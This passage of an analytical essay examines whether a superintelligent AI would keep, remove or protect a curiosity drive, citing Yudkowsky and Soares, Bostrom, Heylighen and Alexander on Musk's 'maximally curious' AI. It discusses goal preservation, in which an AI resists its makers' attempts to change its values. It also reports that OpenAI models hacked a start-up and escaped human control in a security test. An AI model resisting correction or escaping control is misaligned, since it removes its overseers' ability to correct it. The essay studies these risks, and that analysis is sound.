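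The future self would approve of the change, but the present AI makes the decision and judges it by its effect on cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to an alien offering people a pill that would make them obsessed with titanium cubes. Anyone who took it would later beg to stay that way, but hardly anyone would see this as a reason to take it.

They apply the same reasoning to curiosity. An AI that already investigates whenever it expects the answer to be useful would have no reason to want to enjoy investigating. People open car doors to get in and out of cars, and it would be very strange to want a drug that made opening them delightful. The drug wouldn't help anyone get where they were going, and an addict might waste time opening and closing the door. A chess player protects her pawns when this helps her win, and would probably play worse if she became fond of them. Even an AI that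 did want to feel good would have no reason to make the feeling depend on investigating things, because it could make itself feel good all the time.

This argument works only if calculation can also lead an agent to things whose use nobody could have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares, discussing an odd patch of dirt, argued that a mind can learn from past lucky finds which kinds of things to check. Suppose an agent has dug in a thousand odd patches, each dig took one unit of effort, and one of them uncovered treasure worth 5,000 units. The average gain was four units per dig, so the agent should dig in the next odd patch too, even with no idea what is there. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an AI to poke at its surroundings at random, look into minor anomalies and set aside time for topics that seem unimportant, because it has learned from experience that this works.

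They also doubt that human curiosity is a good guide to what is worth knowing. For a long time people were satisfied to think that Thor threw lightning bolts when he was angry. Students who learn how lightning really works often find the mathematics boring, although it is far more useful than the Thor story. The human drive evolved long before science and has not had time to adjust, whereas a superintelligence could change what it investigated after seeing a few examples.

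Musk seems to assume that something like boredom comes with intelligence. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he said there is probably a limit to how much intelligence a car should have, because a very clever car might get bored, as Einstein would if he were stuck in one. But Einstein had a human brain, which evolved to find monotony unpleasant. Yudkowsky and Soares give the counterexample of Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any human without needing to look forward to the thrill of winning.

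The argument against adding a drive is weaker for an agent that calculates badly. The short-sighted agent in the corridor reached the food much sooner with a curiosity bonus, so if it could edit itself, it would have had a good reason to install one. A more capable agent could more safely build a curious helper and leave its own motives alone, just as engineers gave game-playing programs a curiosity bonus without having to change what they themselves wanted. So an agent that doesn't value discovery might use curiosity as a tool for a while, but it would have no reason to keep it once it stopped being useful.

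### Replacing a drive with calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI that starts with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation if it had the chance. If its resources are finite, whatever it uses on pointless puzzles is unavailable for anything else it wants, so it would have a reason to make the change even if it didn't value efficiency for its own sake.

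Whether the replacement is worthwhile depends partly on how much effort the calculation takes. Suppose an agent keeps coming across small anomalies, such as squawks from bathrooms. Investigating one uses up 1 unit. A few turn out to be worth 100 units and the rest nothing. An agent with a strong curiosity drive investigates all of them. Another thinks about each anomaly first and investigates only the valuable ones, which for simplicity it always identifies correctly. The table gives the average gain per anomaly. An agent that ignored every anomaly would gain and lose nothing.

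| Share of anomalies that are valuable | Investigating all of them | Thinking first, at 0.5 units each | Thinking first, at 1.5 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9.00 | 9.40 | 8.40 |
| 1 in 50 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 150 | −0.33 | 0.16 | −0.84 |
| 1 in 500 | −0.80 | −0.30 | −1.30 |

When working out whether to investigate an anomaly takes more effort than investigating it, an agent with a drive to be curious does better than one that calculates, as long as valuable anomalies are common. Someone who hears a squawk, for example, can check in less time than it would take to work out whether checking is worthwhile. When thinking takes little effort, the calculating agent does better from the start. It also has reason to go on investigating for longer, because it still gains when one anomaly in 150 is valuable, while the agent with the drive loses. If valuable anomalies become rarer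 still, neither method is worthwhile. The calculating agent can then stop, but the other loses 0.8 units on every anomaly for as long as it has the drive.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a strong case that choosing actions by calculation takes a great deal of computing power. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of roughly 60 turns, which gives around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside games, there is no limit to what might happen next. Heylighen concludes that no agent could derive everything it does from a single goal, however much computing power it had. Organisms rely instead on what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that do the work of natural selection in advance. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry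 can poison it. Heylighen includes the brain chemistry that regulates curiosity among these mechanisms.

His calculation rules out an exhaustive search, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't propose one. Chess programs beat people without examining every sequence of moves, and an agent can estimate the average value of digging in odd patches of ground with very little arithmetic. Heylighen's argument suggests that a superintelligence would rely on many shortcuts, some of which might look like curiosity. In the table, the shortcut of investigating everything stops being worthwhile when only about one anomaly in 100 is valuable.

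Another reason for caution is that the agent's world model may be wrong. A drive to be curious can make an agent look where its model predicts it will find nothing. The gambler who leaves the better machine after two losses has no reason to go back, but if she were curious she might try it again and discover her mistake. An agent that removed its drive because its mistaken model predicted that the drive was useless would lose one of the few things that could have corrected the model.

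Suppose that keeping the drive uses one part in a million of the agent's resources. The agent thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that its model contains an error that only undirected exploration would reveal, and that such an error would reduce what it could achieve by 5 per cent. The expected loss from removing the drive is then five parts in a million, so the agent should keep it. If the agent puts the chance of such an error at one in 100,000, the expected loss is half a part in a million and it should remove the drive.

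But the agent could get the same protection without a drive to be curious. It could set aside one part in a million of its resources for random experiments and store a copy of its old motives in case it needed to restore them. Doubt about its model of the world therefore gives it a reason to keep some undirected exploration, but not necessarily the drive. The most dangerous case is an agent that is wrong about the world and sure that it is right, because it would see no risk in removing the drive and would go ahead.

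### Protecting a love of discovery

An agent that values discovery for its own sake, by contrast, would have a reason to keep that value. Omohundro and Bostrom both argue that agents have an instrumental reason to prevent changes to their terminal values, because an agent is more likely to achieve something if its future self still wants it. In Omohundro's example, an arsonist wants to alter a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The agent would judge the change by its present love of books and resist. In the same way, an agent that loved discovery would refuse to be changed into one that valued making titanium cubes instead, however many cubes it could then make.

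As in the argument of the alien's pill, a mind has a reason to keep valuing discovery if it already does, and not to start if it doesn't. So whether an agent ends up curious depends on what it valued when it became able to edit itself, not just on its intelligence.

The value of information no longer decides when such an agent stops investigating. A simple rule for it is to pursue an inquiry when

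VOI + v·D > cost

Here VOI is the value of information for the agent's other goals, D is the number of discoveries it expects from the inquiry, and v is the value it places on each discovery for its own sake. VOI and v are in the same units as the cost. For the refinery manager, v is zero. An agent with a positive v can continue the inquiry after VOI has reached zero, as long as v·D is more than the cost.

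By its present standards, such an agent can't improve on its best plan by deleting its love of discovery, even if this gets in the way of everything else it wants. Suppose it wants 200 things, discovery among them, and adds them all up into one score. The deletion would free resources for the other 199, but the agent could already have moved those resources, and would have done so if that raised the score. Good's theorem rests on the same reasoning. This reasoning doesn't apply to a drive that makes the agent act against its own score, as a craving can in people.

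Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might delete part of its goals if storing that part used resources and it would almost never affect a decision. It might delete a love of discovery for this reason if it were nearly certain that nothing was left to discover. Some agents also have preferences about what they value. A man ashamed of his nosiness, for example, might be glad to lose it. Finally, an agent might change its goals to make others trust it, but a mature superintelligence would have little need to.

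An agent that keeps valuing discovery may still not explore much. Suppose it considers one discovery as good as 1,000 titanium cubes. It will explore while a discovery takes fewer resources than making 1,000 cubes. Once the easy discoveries have run out and the next one would take more, it will make cubes instead. Its values would not have changed, and it would start exploring again if an easier discovery turned up. An agent that valued each additional cube and each additional discovery less than the last could divide its resources between the two for as long as discoveries were possible.

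Yudkowsky and Soares think many different minds would end up simply calculating the value of information, but they add that "most likely" doesn't mean "guaranteed". In a footnote, they say that the pressure towards efficiency applies to AIs "if they don't otherwise prefer doing it in an emotional way". An agent that loves discovery has that preference, so it would be an exception. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident in the narrower claim that AIs will not care about the particular form of curiosity that humans have.

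### What training might leave behind

Goal preservation makes an agent's initial drives very important, and people disagree about which drives training will produce. On one view, a machine that learns by reinforcement in a complicated environment will almost certainly need a curiosity drive early on to learn well, so developers will write one into its reward. Once the machine is intelligent enough to examine its own thinking, they can turn the drive off without making it less capable. People can already learn without curiosity; for example, someone who badly wants a qualification will read a dull textbook to the end.

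One objection is that circumstances change. An AI with its curiosity turned off might go into a burning house to rescue someone and fail to notice a fire hose. Supporters of the view reply that a sufficiently intelligent AI would notice that it was overlooking things and correct this. They compare it to the chess program AlphaZero, which needed no built-in drive to protect its queen, even though losing the queen is usually disastrous, because it learned what the queen was worth by playing against itself. They add that a leftover drive could be dangerous, because a curious AI might hesitate to rescue a man from a fire if it wanted to see how people behave in one.

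This plan assumes that the machine's curiosity will keep depending on the bonus its developers gave it. They can set that bonus to zero, but by then training may have made the machine want to explore without one. The fear of death in people is a similar case. One commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* writes that he understands why evolution gave him a wish to survive, but still wouldn't be content to die after having a million children. He would, however, accept death if it served goals he himself cares about.

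The commenter on the same post who called curiosity drives an effective way to train a learner thinks powerful minds will have them by default, unless their makers go to a lot of trouble to avoid them for safety reasons. Gwern disagrees. He thinks deep learning produces whatever abilities increase a system's reward, and that curiosity has no special status among them. He points out that GPT-4 does very well although its designers didn't explicitly build in such drives. A well-trained agent may look curious to a casual observer without valuing information for its own sake, and it will ignore things the observer expected it to examine.

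The networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained on slot machines fit Gwern's description, but programs playing *Montezuma's Revenge* did much better with a bonus. The two sides may therefore be right about different kinds of training. A system that learns mostly from human records, or from tasks with plenty of feedback, needs a drive less than one that has to discover everything for itself. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information, although these would be very unlikely to resemble human curiosity.

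Heylighen, by contrast, says that today's language models have no drives of their own. He traces the drives and values of living things to their need to keep themselves going, which language models don't have. The models get their goals from users, and their preferences from human writing and human feedback. If this is right, a language model explores because a user's request calls for it, and there is no drive for it to keep or remove.

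But Heylighen's account of intelligence gives a reason to keep many different values, presumably including curiosity. An animal that overrides its fear to approach food may hear a twig crack, become afraid again and run. Heylighen argues that competing values like these keep a mind adaptable, and that a superintelligence would keep them because they help it cope with an open-ended and unpredictable world. By the same reasoning, a curiosity that other motives had outweighed for a million years could still matter when something unforeseen happened.

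This instrumental argument weakens as the world becomes more predictable. A mature superintelligence would face fewer surprises than an animal in a forest, and might suppress some of those that remained. Heylighen could answer that no amount of intelligence makes societies or ecosystems predictable. That reply is good if the superintelligence has to deal with living people, but weaker if it only makes titanium cubes in empty space.

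His confidence about language models is also open to question. He expects them to choose their intermediate steps by the commonsense and ethical norms they absorb from human writing, with guardrails to prevent exceptions. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reported in July that, according to OpenAI, some of its most advanced models hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test. So the norms a model absorbs from human writing don't reliably determine what it will do, and they may not determine how it treats its own motives either.

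### The "maximally curious" AI

Under Musk's proposal, the makers would choose curiosity as a goal rather than leave it to chance. He still held this view in July 2026, the day before OpenAI's disclosure, when he said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that the most important thing for AI safety is for AI to be as truth-seeking and curious as possible, and that he thinks such an AI would foster humanity. But he had told Patel in February that he was talking about probabilities, and that an AI would not necessarily keep to the mission of understanding the universe.

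If the plan succeeded, goal preservation suggests that the curiosity would last, because the AI would have the same reason to protect it as Omohundro's book lover has to protect its love of books. But an AI that stays curious can still lose interest in a particular subject, so Alexander's objection that it would eventually know enough about human flourishing still applies. He adds that after a thousand years of studying humans, it would surely find a race of lizard people more interesting. Musk expects the AI to want to see where humanity goes, but Alexander thinks it could find out more easily by scanning people and simulating them.

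How long the AI would stay curious also depends on which facts it wants. The essay *maximal curiousity is not useful* observes that people don't value all truths equally. They care far more about what Arthur said to Bob about Charlie than about how many valence electrons a carbon atom has. To give a machine this sort of curiosity, its makers would have to reconcile the interests of many people, turn them into a training objective, and make sure the machine adopted it. The essay concludes that this is as hard as giving the machine human values.

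In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers several kinds of curiosity that would pass the same tests in training. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, because children would give it more to keep track of. One that found complexity interesting might replace people with random noise, which is more complex by some definitions. That AI would never run out of new things to observe, like the program that keeps watching television static. By contrast, the AI that emptied the solar system to be sure of knowing every atom in it would have nothing left there to be curious about.

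Musk's preferred method of training may not produce any of these drives. He expects future AIs to learn by designing technologies and testing whether they work, because a design can't work unless it obeys physics. In tests of rockets, for example, an AI that only wanted working rockets would score as well as one that loved finding out why they work. Once further research could no longer improve the rockets, only the second AI would continue, but by then the makers could do little to change an AI's drives.

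Alexander's last objection is that if Musk built an AI that followed his orders, he could order it to be curious, see what happened, and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. If he made curiosity its goal from the beginning, he would lose that control. Goal preservation would make the control hard to regain, because an AI that avoids changing its own curiosity will also resist its makers' attempts to change it. So the makers would need to choose the right kind of curiosity before the AI became able to resist them, using tests that several kinds can pass.

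Musk has since offered a reason for an AI to value people that doesn't depend on curiosity. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports that in a December interview he questioned whether a superintelligence would be resilient enough to remain reliable, and suggested that humans, who are well adapted to Earth, could serve as a safeguard. This instrumental value would fall as the AI became more robust, and a mature superintelligence that had secured itself against breakdown would have little use for the safeguard.
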